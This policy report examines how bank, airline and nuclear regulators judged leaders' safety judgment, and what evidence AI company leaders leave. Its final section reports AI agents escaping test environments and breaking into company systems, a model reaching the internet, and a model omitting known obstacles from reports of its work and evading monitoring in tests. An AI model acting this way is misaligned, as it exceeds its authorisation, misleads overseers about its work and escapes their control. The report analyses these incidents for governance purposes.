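| March 2023 | Were still preparing an informal enforcement agreement when the bank failed |

The supervisors reached an unfavourable judgment about the bank's leaders about seven months before it failed. The lower ratings limited the company's ability to grow through acquisitions but did not make it protect itself against higher interest rates. By the time the bank failed, it had 31 open supervisory criticisms, about three times as many as similar banks.

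The Federal Reserve (2023) gave two explanations. Supervisors did not fully appreciate how vulnerable the bank had become as it grew larger and more complex, and when they did find weaknesses, they did not do enough to make the bank fix them. A reviewer of AI leaders could make either mistake.

In one episode from the review, the bank's own model showed that rising interest rates would take the bank past a limit it had set for itself. In April 2022 the managers changed the model's assumption about how long depositors would leave their money in the bank. The measured risk fell, although the bonds and deposits were the same.

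A reviewer who asked only whether Silicon Valley Bank was within its limit would have found an improvement. To see the problem, the reviewer would have needed to know that the assumption had changed and to ask what evidence supported the change. Shortly before a model is due for release, an AI company could similarly change the test that decides whether the model is dangerous.

Observers disagreed about the lesson. The blog bankregblog, in *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, highlighted the review's finding that a change in supervisory stance had impeded effective supervision, partly by lowering standards. On this account, examiners needed more support to act on what they saw.

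In testimony published by the House Oversight Committee (2023), a witness argued instead that examiners had drifted into something like management consulting. The witness called for a structural reform, beyond tougher supervision or extra rules, that would direct examiners towards the core financial risks that brought the bank down.

The chronology partly supports the witness. The supervisors criticised governance in general six months before they criticised the interest rate model. A finding that board oversight is weak, even if correct, does not identify which bet could destroy the bank. But the November 2021 criticism concerned liquidity, one of the core risks, and the bank still failed to fix the problems, so better-targeted criticism alone would not have been enough.

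The Federal Reserve's inspector general took a middle position in its *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023). One of its recommendations was for guidance telling supervisors of large banks to assess forward-looking risks as well as financial indicators. Sants had promised something similar in London fourteen years earlier.

One bank's failure can't establish that management ratings predict failure. The Fed's vice chair for supervision, Michelle Bowman, pointed out in 2025 that about two-thirds of the largest US financial institutions had unsatisfactory ratings in the first half of 2024, although most of them met capital and liquidity expectations. If so many banks receive a poor rating and survive, the rating gives little warning about any particular one. Some may have survived because the rating made them improve, but it is difficult to tell how many.

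### Britain and the United States reconsider

Bowman used that mismatch to argue that supervisors put too much weight on governance, and the Fed changed its rules in November 2025. The Fed rates a large bank's parent company separately on capital, liquidity, and governance and controls. A company used to lose its "well managed" status if any one of these ratings was deficient. It now keeps that status if only one rating is deficient and that rating is in the milder of the two deficient grades.

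Silicon Valley Bank's parent company had one rating in that milder grade, for governance and controls. The company would have counted as well managed under the new test, although the separate score of 3 for the bank's own management would still have led to restrictions.

Two other US bank regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, proposed a related change in October 2025. Examiners would generally reserve formal criticism for practices that could materially harm a bank's finances, and would pay less attention to policies and paperwork. This could help examiners focus on the most serious dangers, but it could also make it harder for them to object to a reckless leader whose bank still looks healthy, as Silicon Valley Bank did until interest rates rose.

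In Britain, the Treasury, the PRA and the FCA consulted in July 2025 on a lighter version of the senior managers regime. The Treasury wanted to halve the burden on firms. It proposed removing the certification rules from legislation, so that the regulators could design a more flexible replacement, and requiring advance approval for fewer senior posts. Under the proposals, a named person would still answer for each important part of the business.

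The complaints were mostly about delay, cost and attention to minor matters. They don't mean that either country has concluded that judging executives is impossible, but they do show that political support for such reviews can fade once a crisis is over. A regulator of AI companies would be asking for similar powers before any catastrophe had occurred, and might find support even harder to keep.

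### Did banks take less risk?

The strongest claim for the British regime comes from the PRA's own evaluation in 2020. The PRA surveyed firms, and roughly 95 percent of those that responded said the regime was having a positive effect on how individuals behaved. That is encouraging, and people plausibly take more care when they are named in a document as responsible. But the firms were answering their own regulator, and the survey recorded their opinion of their behaviour rather than the risks they took.

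The European Banking Federation complains that the 2026 draft would add to the rules without clear evidence that this would make banks safer. It asks what would happen in practice if the guidelines did not exist. The federation would like the answer to be "very little", but supervisors should be able to answer the question too.

The available figures don't show whether financial supervisors have managed to judge executives' judgment. The FSA's 51 interviews show that supervisors were busy, the withdrawn applications show that some candidates did not get through, and the survey records what firms thought. None of this shows that a bank took less risk because a supervisor had assessed its executives' judgment.

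The effect would be hard to measure even with full access to the files. Governments made banks hold much more capital in the same years, which would have made them safer whoever was in charge. A country's banks also usually come under a new regime on the same day, so there are no similar banks outside it to compare them with.

Britain applied its regime to banks from March 2016, to insurers from December 2018 and to most other financial firms from December 2019. A researcher could check whether each group became more cautious when the regime began to apply to it, compared with the groups not yet covered. The comparison would be rough because insurers and banks take different kinds of risk, but it would be better evidence than a survey. An AI regulator could plan for such a comparison by bringing companies into a review at different times.

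## How do aviation and nuclear regulators judge leaders' attitude to safety?

A mistake by the head of an airline or a nuclear company can kill people who had no part in the decision, whereas a banker's mistake usually costs money. US aviation and nuclear regulators have therefore asked openly whether they can trust a company's leaders with safety. In at least one case, a regulator refused a licence largely because of one man's record.

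### The airline fitness test

An airline needs approval from two US authorities. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies that it can operate safely. The Department of Transportation, which oversees the FAA, decides whether the company is "fit, willing, and able" to fly.

The Department of Transportation assesses an airline's fitness by the competence of its key managers, the money available for its plans, and its compliance disposition, meaning how likely it is to obey the rules, judging by its record. An airline must remain fit to keep its licence, and one that stops flying must prove its fitness again before it resumes.

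The checks on competence and finances resemble those in banking. The check on compliance disposition differs because the department has to predict behaviour, whereas European bank supervisors start by presuming good repute.

The Department of Transportation gives most weight to how an airline responds when the FAA raises a safety problem, according to *Order 96-9-36* (1996), its ruling on the airline ValuJet. It also credits airlines that report their own violations. Indictments and adverse findings by courts or other agencies count against an airline, but pending lawsuits and unproven allegations generally don't. One small fine isn't enough either. ValuJet had paid $20,000 for breaking advertising rules, and the department remarked that nearly every major US airline had paid similar penalties.

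Not knowing about a problem is a weak defence for managers. In *Boston-Maine Airways Corp. v. United States Department of Transportation*, an airline's managers had let the department go on believing false information about the airline's finances. The D.C. Circuit accepted the department's conclusion that the managers knew or should have known of the problem, and that this showed a lack of both competence and compliance disposition.

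The department came closest to judging a leader's attitude in 1994, when it refused to license a proposed airline called ATX. Its founder, Frank Lorenzo, had controlled Eastern and Continental, and the department found that their safety problems had worsened under him. Eastern had pressed pilots to fly aircraft they considered unsafe and discouraged mechanics from doing adequate maintenance. Lorenzo could not identify anything he had ever done to improve safety at his airlines. The department also saw no reason, from how he pursued his application, to expect a better attitude to regulation.

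A reviewer could put the same question to the head of an AI company. The candidate would have to name an action instead of giving an opinion, but a prepared candidate could always name something, so the reviewer would need to find out what the company had given up to do it. The ATX decision is also an awkward precedent, because at least 125 members of Congress had written to oppose Lorenzo, and a department under that much pressure might have rejected a better candidate too. A federal court nevertheless upheld the refusal.

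### ValuJet returns to service

The low-fare airline ValuJet began flying in October 1993 and grew quickly. On 11 May 1996 one of its aircraft crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people on board. The FAA had already begun a special review of the airline in February, and intensified it after the crash. In June ValuJet agreed to stop flying. The FAA's head, David Hinson, cited maintenance deficiencies across the airline and poor control over the contractors who did much of the work, according to the Los Angeles Times (1996).

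ValuJet needed its operating certificate back from the FAA and a new finding of fitness from the Department of Transportation before it could resume flying. The flight attendants' union argued that the airline was unfit as long as Robert Priddy, its chairman, and Lewis Jordan, its president, were involved. Two other objectors jointly asked for a hearing on whether the two men had shown "benign neglect, poor judgment or reckless disregard" for safety.

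This was a direct request to assess safety judgment. The department refused a hearing, decided the case on written submissions and answered a narrower question. It found no evidence that ValuJet's officials had deliberately or negligently violated FAA rules, or had adopted policies that made violations likely. It accepted that Jordan and Priddy were ultimately responsible for the airline's past problems. But it gave them credit for correcting those problems, in part before anyone required them to, and held that running an airline through a bad period does not by itself make an executive unfit.

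Jordan and Priddy kept their jobs, but ValuJet changed how it operated. It cut the number of outside maintenance contractors, standardised its cockpits and revised its organisation, as the Los Angeles Times' *ValuJet Gets OK to Resume Some Flights* reported. It also hired a senior vice president for maintenance. The FAA assigned seven full-time inspectors to the airline, three more than before the grounding, according to the Los Angeles Times' *ValuJet May Be Back in the Air Next Week*.

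The department blamed much of the trouble on ValuJet's rapid growth. No rule had forbidden the airline to grow so fast, so the decision was a matter of judgment, and apparently a bad one. The department did not examine why the two men had made it. Instead, ValuJet could not operate more than 15 aircraft unless the FAA agreed, and had to give the department 45 days' notice of any increase. This was sensible because it would work whether or not the managers had learned anything.

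ValuJet's managers may not have learned much. In December the FAA refused to let the airline expand. ValuJet had already sold 15,000 tickets for flights it could no longer operate, according to CNN Money's *ValuJet expansion halted* (1996). Selling seats before getting permission suggests some impatience with the regulator, although the FAA gave no reason for its refusal and may not have considered the managers.

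Charles Hunnicutt, an assistant secretary at the Department of Transportation, signed the final decision on 26 September 1996. In practice he depended heavily on the FAA. The department explained that it had never found an airline unfit because of someone's safety record alone unless the FAA agreed. The FAA had investigated the airline's operations and concluded that it would comply with the rules under its current managers. The department treated this finding about compliance as nearly enough to settle its judgment of the managers themselves.

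Hunnicutt also decided before anyone had established why the aircraft crashed. Federal accident investigators reported in August 1997 that chemical oxygen generators had started a fire in the cargo hold. They blamed the contractor that had packed the generators. They also blamed ValuJet for failing to oversee its contractors and the FAA for not requiring smoke detectors and fire suppression in such holds. So the department had relied on assurance from the FAA, whose own decisions had contributed to the accident.

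The union asked the department to delay ValuJet's return while the union went to court. Under the legal test, it had to show an injury that was "both certain and great". It cited a case in which a court had suspended a nuclear plant's licence because an accident could be catastrophic. The department replied that the nuclear case involved substantial evidence that the regulator had neglected evacuation planning, and that an airline crash would do far less harm than a nuclear accident. A regulator that had to prove certain injury could never act against an AI leader over a catastrophe that had not yet happened. The nuclear case is more helpful because the court considered how large the disaster could be, but the judges could also cite a specific breach.

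### What would a "demonstrated" attitude be?

Australian law may address attitude more directly. Regulation 11.055 of the *Civil Aviation Safety Regulations 1998* (AustLII) appears to let the country's aviation authority consider an applicant's demonstrated attitude towards complying with safety rules when it decides whether the person is fit and proper. That wording is unconfirmed and needs checking against the current regulation before it is used as a precedent for a rule on AI leaders.

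In ordinary usage, "demonstrated" would require conduct that other people can check. An operator might demonstrate a good attitude by grounding an aircraft on a profitable day or by reporting a breach that nobody else had noticed, but not just by telling an interviewer that safety comes first. The word also protects applicants, because an official could not refuse someone merely on suspicion of a bad attitude.

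An attitude to safety rules is still different from an attitude to danger, because someone can follow every rule and take no interest in hazards the rules leave out. In an industry with few rules, leaders would also have few chances to show their attitude to rules.

### The Three Mile Island hearings

Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania had two nuclear reactors. Unit 2 partly melted down on 28 March 1979. Unit 1 was undamaged and already shut for refuelling, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered it to stay shut until hearings had established whether the company could run it safely. Thirteen parties took part in the hearings, which lasted more than 155 days spread over several years.

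The allegations about the company's integrity multiplied as the hearings went on:

- The NRC's staff investigated two senior operators for cheating on licence examinations.
- Harold Hartman, a former Unit 2 operator, alleged that staff had manipulated leak tests before the accident and falsified or destroyed the results. The operating company, Metropolitan Edison, later pleaded guilty to one criminal charge and did not contest six others.
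- An engineer named Parks said that managers had harassed him for complaining about safety procedures during the clean-up.
- Herman Dieckamp, president of the parent company, had assured a congressman in May 1979 that there was no evidence anyone had withheld information. He added that nobody seemed to have recognised a pressure spike during the accident as a sign of damage to the reactor core. The hearings had to establish whether this was true.

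In its decision, *Memorandum and Order* (1985), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked whether there was reasonable assurance that the company had enough character to run the plant safely and within the rules. It defined character as candour, truthfulness, willingness to obey regulatory requirements, and acceptance of responsibility for protecting the public. It looked for a pattern of behaviour, including attempts to put things right, and generally did not judge isolated acts. It assessed competence separately, by asking whether the company had suitable staff, resources and organisation.

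Accepting responsibility for the public is close to safety judgment, but the commissioners' evidence on it was mostly about honesty. They criticised managers for being slow to admit the cheating and discipline those responsible, and noted with approval that the managers now accepted responsibility for the cheating. They did not ask how likely the managers thought another accident was, or what the managers would give up to prevent one.

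On 29 May 1985 the commissioners allowed Unit 1 to restart, relying largely on changes in personnel. A new company, GPU Nuclear, had replaced Metropolitan Edison, and eight of its twelve most senior employees had joined the group since the accident. The training department had grown from 7 people to 55. Three outside directors formed a safety committee with its own staff, and its reports went to the NRC and the public. With two named exceptions, nobody who had operated Unit 2 before the accident could hold a responsible post at Unit 1 without the NRC's permission.

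The NRC's staff found the question difficult. In 1984 they concluded that they would probably have opposed the restart if they had known earlier about the pattern of conduct at Metropolitan Edison. But they accepted GPU Nuclear because of its corrective action and its managers at the time.

The commissioners allowed the restart before the hearing board had ruled on Dieckamp's message. He no longer ran the nuclear company from day to day, although he still sat on its board and was president of its parent. The commissioners decided that even a finding of wrongdoing against him would not be a reason to shut the plant. Keeping him out of daily decisions let them restart the reactor without first settling whether he was honest. An AI regulator might find it harder to keep a leader out of daily decisions if that leader was a founder who controlled the company.

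Commissioner James Asselstine dissented. The Los Angeles Times (1985) reported that he complained of "Band-Aid, short-term fixes" that did not address the root causes in the company's character. Nunzio Palladino, the NRC's chairman, replied that the management faults of 1979 had been corrected. They disagreed partly about whether a company's habits survive when most of its senior managers leave. The hearings could not really settle that, because Unit 1 had not run under the new managers.

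In May 1982 a majority of voters in three nearby counties also opposed the restart in a non-binding referendum. The commissioners replied that Congress had told them to decide using their own expert judgment and their detailed safety requirements. Because the law and the NRC had already decided how much risk was acceptable, the managers' risk appetite played almost no part in the case.

The NRC could also check its prediction easily. It made the company raise the reactor's power in stages and ordered extra supervision, though it attributed both measures to the plant's six idle years, not to doubts about character. The NRC's *Systematic Assessment of Licensee Performance* (1986) examined how Unit 1 performed between September 1985 and January 1986. If the new managers had been careless about routine work, inspectors would probably have found signs of it within months.

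### The South Texas Project

Houston Lighting & Power was still building the two Texas reactors it wanted to run, so the NRC had to judge the company's leaders without any record of how they operated the reactors. The evidence came from the construction site. NRC investigators had looked into complaints that construction staff intimidated quality inspectors, and had found faults in the concrete and welding. The NRC fined the company $100,000 in 1980.

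The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Staff Memorandum on Standards for Evaluating Managerial Competence and Corporate Character* says that in September of that year the commissioners ordered an early hearing on the company's managerial competence and corporate character. Under their order, a company that abdicated responsibility for the work, or knowledge of it, could lose its licence for that reason alone.

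The idea of abdicating knowledge is useful because it covers leaders who arrange not to hear about a danger and so fail to notice it. Under the NRC's standard, unlike Britain's criminal offence for bankers, not knowing was itself a failing.

A licensing board provisionally ruled in the company's favour on 14 March 1984. Quadrex, a consulting firm, had heavily criticised the main contractor's engineering in a 1981 review, and opponents said the company should have given the report to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sooner. The NRC later recorded that the board had made its findings on character and competence depend on a further hearing about the report. An appeal board declined in February 1985 to review those findings because they were not final. The NRC's *Memorandum and Order* (1986) notes that the licensing board confirmed in two decisions that summer that the company had adequate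 character and competence.

The board mainly judged whether the company had controlled its contractor and told the regulator what it knew. Both are part of good safety management, but here they concerned concrete, welds and design work for which engineers already had standards. The process also took almost six years from the commissioners' order. In that time, a frontier AI developer could replace its most capable model several times, and perhaps its chief executive.

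### What these regulators had to work with

Airline and nuclear regulators could reach a decision about leaders because they already had a large amount of material about the companies.

| Material | Airlines and reactors | Frontier AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Written rules | Detailed federal requirements for maintenance, training and construction | Few binding technical standards; companies set many of their own limits |
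| Incident reports | Long-standing duties to report faults, including minor ones | Recent duties to report serious incidents in some places |
| Inspectors | Seven assigned full-time to ValuJet; eleven NRC professionals at Three Mile Island | Outside testing, but apparently no public inspectors stationed at a company |
| Operating history | Decades of experience with similar machines | A few years, with frequent changes of model |

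A long operating history helps regulators judge leaders, but the South Texas reactors had none and ValuJet had flown for less than three years. Written rules seem more important. Without them, the FAA could not have listed what ValuJet had to fix, and the department could not have given the airline credit for fixing it. Anyone proposing an aviation-style agency for AI would have to supply such rules before the agency could infer much from compliance.

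As a temporary substitute, a reviewer could compare the company's own published commitments with what it did. But this would favour leaders who promised very little, since they would have fewer commitments to break. Federal rules avoid this problem because every airline must meet the same requirements.

Inspectors are also valuable, especially for learning what employees say when managers aren't present, but they don't guarantee safety. ValuJet already had four full-time FAA inspectors, yet its problems became serious enough to ground the whole airline.

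### Did anyone judge an unfamiliar danger?

A sceptic could object that these regulators only judged whether leaders obeyed rules about hazards engineers already understood. AI leaders would face dangers that nobody has seen and that the rules may not mention.

The ValuJet case largely supports the sceptic. Oxygen generators were a known hazard, and in 1986 one started a fire that destroyed an empty airliner in Chicago. During the fitness case, members of the public raised concerns about the generators and the danger of smoke. The department considered these points outside its inquiry and referred them to the FAA. It therefore assessed the managers without considering the hazard that had probably killed the passengers.

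The accident at Three Mile Island is a better test because the operators did not understand what was happening. A relief valve had stuck open, and misleading instrument readings led them to cut back the emergency cooling. Much the same thing had happened in September 1977 at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio, without damaging the reactor. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors had warned that such an event could be far worse at full power, but the operators at Three Mile Island never received new instructions.

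So others knew about the danger, even though it was unfamiliar to the plant's staff. A reviewer assessing safety judgment would have asked what the company's managers did to learn from near misses elsewhere, and whether they acted before a regulator told them to. The restart hearings examined training and the response to the accident, but the dispute about character was mainly about cheating, leak tests and Dieckamp's message.

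The objection applies less well to Lorenzo's case, because his inability to name one safety improvement would have been troubling even if his airlines had broken no rules. But the dangers at Eastern were ordinary ones, such as inadequate maintenance budgets and pilots who felt unable to refuse an aircraft.

The sceptic is probably right that none of these regulators tested how a leader estimates an unfamiliar risk. But honesty and compliance also matter for new dangers. A company usually learns of one through a strange test result or a worried employee. If staff falsify tests, or managers punish people who complain, the warning may never reach anyone who could act on it. Studies that link safety culture to plant performance offer some evidence that these habits matter. A reviewer could therefore reject a leader with some confidence on evidence of either practice, but a leader with a clean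 record might still badly misjudge the size of a new risk.

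## What evidence do AI leaders leave of how they weigh catastrophic risk?

Most of the evidence about an AI leader is in the company's files, and outsiders usually see only what the company chooses to publish. Airline and nuclear regulators had their own inspectors' reports, but a reviewer of an AI leader would need to know what to ask the company for.

| Evidence | What it can show | Who holds it | How it could mislead |
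|---|---|---|---|
| Release and training decisions | Where a leader stops, and at what price | Executives and safety staff | A product delay can pass for caution |
| Responses to warnings | How quickly a leader investigates bad news | Safety staff and outside testers | People remember the warnings that came true and forget the false alarms |
| Treatment of dissenters | Whether bad news can reach the leader | Personnel departments, current and former staff | Critics may have other grievances, and frightened staff stay silent |
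| Commitments kept or changed | Whether a leader accepts limits in advance | The public, if someone saves old versions | Vague promises are easy to keep |
| Safety resources | What a leader will pay for | Finance and computing teams | A company can relabel ordinary product work as safety |
| Board minutes | Who knew what, who objected and who prevailed | The company secretary | Lawyers may remove the disagreement |
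| Pay and ownership | What a leader gains from a release | The board, and investors in listed companies | Shares can matter far more than salary |
| Incident disclosure | Whether a company looks for trouble and admits it | Security staff and affected organisations | A company that looks harder finds more |

Release and training decisions are the most direct evidence, but only when the reviewer can see what the leader gave up. Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract when it refused to allow unrestricted use of its model, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card on AI companies from a non-profit that works to reduce extreme risks from technology. The company was worried about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The index's reviewers still criticised its other military work. The refusal suggests that Anthropic's leaders will give up a contract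 to keep limits on how their model is used, but it is much weaker evidence of how likely they think a catastrophe is.

The institute's reviewers thought Meta's written whistleblowing policy was reasonable, but found that the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, a contract that stops someone from criticising their employer. A reviewer who read only the policy would have missed this.

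Anthropic's attitude to dissent is harder to judge. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on stress-testing its models' alignment, stayed. He has put the risk that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent, and has said publicly that his company has no plan yet for making superintelligent systems safe. Anthropic probably tolerates dissent, since he can say this and keep his job, but a reviewer would still want an example of a decision that changed because of what he said.

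### Money, minutes and time

A company's other obligations can give its executives stronger incentives than their contracts do. On 26 October, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document US companies publish before selling shares to the public. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* reports that the company has committed to buy $475 billion of computing capacity over the next decade and cannot cancel most of it. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the commitments at roughly $800 billion. Either amount gives Anthropic's leaders a strong reason to keep selling new models, whatever their bonus plans reward.

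Ownership also determines who can overrule whom. Public shareholders will have no say in how Anthropic is run, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). The founders and employees can together overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is supposed to keep the company to its public mission. A reviewer would therefore need to examine the founders before the trust.

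In the same filing, Anthropic warned investors that advanced AI could pose catastrophic or existential risks. Companies use the risk section of a filing to list everything that might go wrong, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence of what any executive believes.

Board papers may soon become better evidence. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, each should have an independent board committee that receives safety reports from an internal team and from outside assessors. If the companies follow through, those reports would show what directors knew and when. But Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI face an antitrust lawsuit over an alleged agreement to improve their products more slowly, so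 a company's lawyers may prefer that its minutes give no reason for a delay.

Safety budgets are easy to inflate, so time may be a better measure of resources. Rosenbacke and colleagues want each company to publish how long it took to build a model and how long an independent team took to check it. They accept that a long check can be inadequate and a short one excellent. They worry about "review debt", which builds up when a company starts on its next model before it has dealt with the problems it found in the last.

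### OpenAI's pauses and its withheld model

Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing escaped their restricted environments. They broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Rosenbacke and colleagues, citing the findings of a UN scientific panel, report that engineers had noticed some of the unauthorised activity in May but understood its significance only after an audit in July.

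Those two months could mean that OpenAI's leaders were slow to recognise a hazard, or that an engineer saw one odd event among thousands and had no reason to tell an executive. The ticket or message from May would help decide between these readings by showing who received the report and how they classified it. If the report never left the engineering team, the reviewer should ask what staff had been told to pass on to their superiors.

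OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August, as it explained in *Path to Astra*. In September a research model briefly gained limited internet access, and OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models. It resumed 11 days later, on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. By then OpenAI had tightened its security and cut its frontier training off from the internet. It has also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

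The date of the September incident also affects the verdict. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* gives 2 September, while the Press Trust of India gave 20 September. The later date is probably right because it fits an 11-day pause, in which case OpenAI stopped almost immediately. If the earlier date is right, it waited more than two weeks. OpenAI could confirm the date from its incident log.

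If OpenAI did stop at once, its leaders may have become more cautious after July, or they may have been reacting to a scandal that had already made the company look careless. The best evidence for caution would be a rule from July or August specifying what would trigger the next pause. An email in which safety staff asked for a full pause in July and an executive refused would support the second explanation.

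In late September OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company said the model was not good enough at staying within its authorisation or at telling users what work it had done (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). OpenAI released its replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, days before Anthropic's expected stock market debut. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promoted better results on demanding work at lower cost.

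GPT-6.2's test results make the earlier decision more puzzling. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that the model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra, released in September, to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. That sounds close to one of the two faults that led OpenAI to withhold GPT-6.1. OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 was better at evading one kind of monitoring in some tests. It was the first model OpenAI had released outside the company that met its "High" threshold for speeding up AI research.

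One innocent explanation is that GPT-6.1 may have been far worse than either of the others, and GPT-6.2 may have improved on it a great deal. An outside test by Gray Swan, an AI safety company, also favours the new model. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated on 0.8 percent of the relevant tests, the lowest rate of any model in Gray Swan's new tracker, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

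A reviewer would need GPT-6.1's results and the pass mark OpenAI applied to them in September. If GPT-6.2 met the same mark, OpenAI's leaders set a standard and waited until they could meet it. If the mark had changed by November, commercial pressure becomes a more likely explanation. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document for the new model, has a change log that should help a reviewer spot later edits to the published findings, but it would not reveal a change to an internal pass mark.

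### Anthropic's dropped pledge and late discoveries

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development of models for which it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that under the new version of its safety policy, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

Anthropic's leaders may have learned that pausing while others continue can increase the total danger, a defence that chief executive D could also give. Or they may have kept the promise while it required no sacrifice and dropped it when it began to threaten their plans. Both explanations also fit what Anthropic told investors in October. Mowshowitz reads the filing as saying that Anthropic will let outside evaluators into the company but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does.

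The paper that Anthropic's decision-makers read before they approved the change would be useful evidence. If it contained an estimate of how pausing alone would affect the overall risk, and staff had begun work on it well before any model approached the old threshold, that would suggest the change came from learning. If it was mostly about revenue or the next launch, that would suggest the company's commitment had weakened. A reviewer could also check earlier drafts to see whether anyone proposed a weaker pledge that would still have required some sacrifice.

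Anthropic's incident disclosures can be disputed in a similar way. After OpenAI revealed its own incidents, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of past tests. It found three cases, and later a fourth, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The earliest dated from April, according to the Anadolu Agency.

Anthropic deserves credit for searching for incidents and publishing the results, which many companies would have been tempted to avoid. But the incidents had gone unnoticed for up to three months, and the company looked only after something similar had embarrassed a rival. The order to begin the search would help show whether Anthropic was acting out of candour or self-protection, particularly if it recorded what the company planned to do with bad results. Any earlier message from an employee who had noticed one of the incidents would also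 help.

In August Anthropic halted its external cybersecurity tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, as it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The length of a pause is weak evidence of how much money it cost. If Anthropic moved its chips to other training, it may have lost almost nothing, but leaving them idle would have been expensive. Its computing logs would show which it did.

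Anthropic also chose not to give Claude Mythos 5.1 to Britain's AI Security Institute for testing before release, which Mondaq describes as a first for a major model. The company may have thought its other tests were enough, or it may have wanted to avoid a delay or an awkward result. Its correspondence with the institute would probably show why. The testing was voluntary, so Anthropic broke no rule, and a reviewer who looked only for violations would miss the decision.

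### Google and Meta

Google has confirmed an incident in its own testing. A reviewer would also need to know when staff first noticed it, whether they told the executives, and whether Google confirmed it only after a journalist asked. The reviewer would find most of this in the incident log and the press office's emails.

The Future of Life Institute also could not establish which body inside Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, can stop a release independently of its executives. A reviewer could ask for the document that delegates this authority and for examples of its use. If nobody has ever used the authority, the body may not be able to stop a release in practice.

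Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in September that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. He was answering calls for an industry-wide slowdown, and he cited the delay to suggest that the slowdown was unnecessary. That gave him a reason to describe the delay as a safety decision. Large software projects also run late for reasons unrelated to safety. Meta's dated list of problems that had to be fixed before launch would be more convincing than his account, especially if it showed that the safety problems were the last to be fixed.

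According to the institute, all four companies have weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause unilaterally. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it. Because Anthropic's rivals retreated too, a reviewer also has reason not to judge its leaders by the February change alone.

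### Who decided, and what did it cost?

The table covers the same questions for each decision, as of early December 2026. Most entries are based on the companies' statements about themselves.

| Decision | What was known, and when | Who decided | Cost to the company | Did outside pressure come first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI paused training in September | A model had just reached the internet; similar incidents went back to May | Unclear | 11 days of its most advanced training | Yes, after the Hugging Face break-in |
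| OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 in late September | The model had done poorly at staying within its authorisation | Unclear, though leaders can overrule the safety advisers | About two months' delay to an upgrade | Yes |
| Anthropic dropped its pause pledge in February | Rivals could continue while it paused | Unclear | None at once; it avoided a possible later cost | Mainly competition |
| Anthropic disclosed incidents from July | The first occurred in April; Anthropic found them in July | Unclear | Embarrassment and the cost of the search | Yes, from OpenAI's disclosure |
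| Anthropic paused some training in August | It had found its own incidents in July | Unclear | Several weeks of some training | Yes |
| Google confirmed a test incident | Unclear when staff first knew | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Meta delayed Muse | Safety and security concerns, on Zuckerberg's account | Probably Zuckerberg, who controls the company | Lost time, amount unclear | Unclear |

For a suitability review, the biggest gap is in the column on who decided, because these reviews assess people and almost all the public evidence is about companies. A chief executive is responsible for what the company does, but a reviewer would want to know whether they ordered a pause, merely accepted it or had to be talked into it, since each would suggest a different kind of leader.

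Outside pressure also came before most of the cautious decisions. That doesn't make the decisions insincere, since sensible people respond to new evidence. But it leaves few cases from 2026 that show what these leaders do without such pressure. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon is more informative, because the company was under pressure to give way.

These decisions also seem to have required little sacrifice. OpenAI could keep selling GPT-6 Astra while it worked on a replacement for GPT-6.1, and 11 days is a short time. None of the decisions resembles giving up a model for good, so they can't show whether any of the leaders would do that.

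### A record from before the outcome

Many of these disputes would be easier to settle if the companies had written down their reasons at the time. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that an AI company write a record of every important decision before acting on it. The record would state who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, who decided, and whether the company could still stop or reverse it. Someone would later add the outcome.

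The proposed record would cover more than release decisions, because earlier choices may make a release almost inevitable before executives vote on it. It would also show which tests a company ran and which incidents it classed as minor. For OpenAI in May, the record would include the name of the person who decided that the strange activity was unimportant, and the names of anyone who disagreed. A company would also keep a register of the AI agents it leaves running, listing each agent's owner, purpose and expiry date.

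The person who challenges a decision should be someone whose pay and promotion don't depend on it going ahead. An outside supervisor would read the full record, while the public would get a summary naming the person who made the decision. The supervisor would keep the challengers' names confidential so that junior staff could object safely.

After a serious incident, reviewers would judge the leader's decision process by asking whether the leader disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty, answered warnings in writing and refrained from retaliating against critics. A leader could defend a reasonable decision that turned out badly, but not a failure to give a reason for ignoring a warning. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare judging by results to ranking surgeons by their death rates, which tempts surgeons to turn away the sickest patients.

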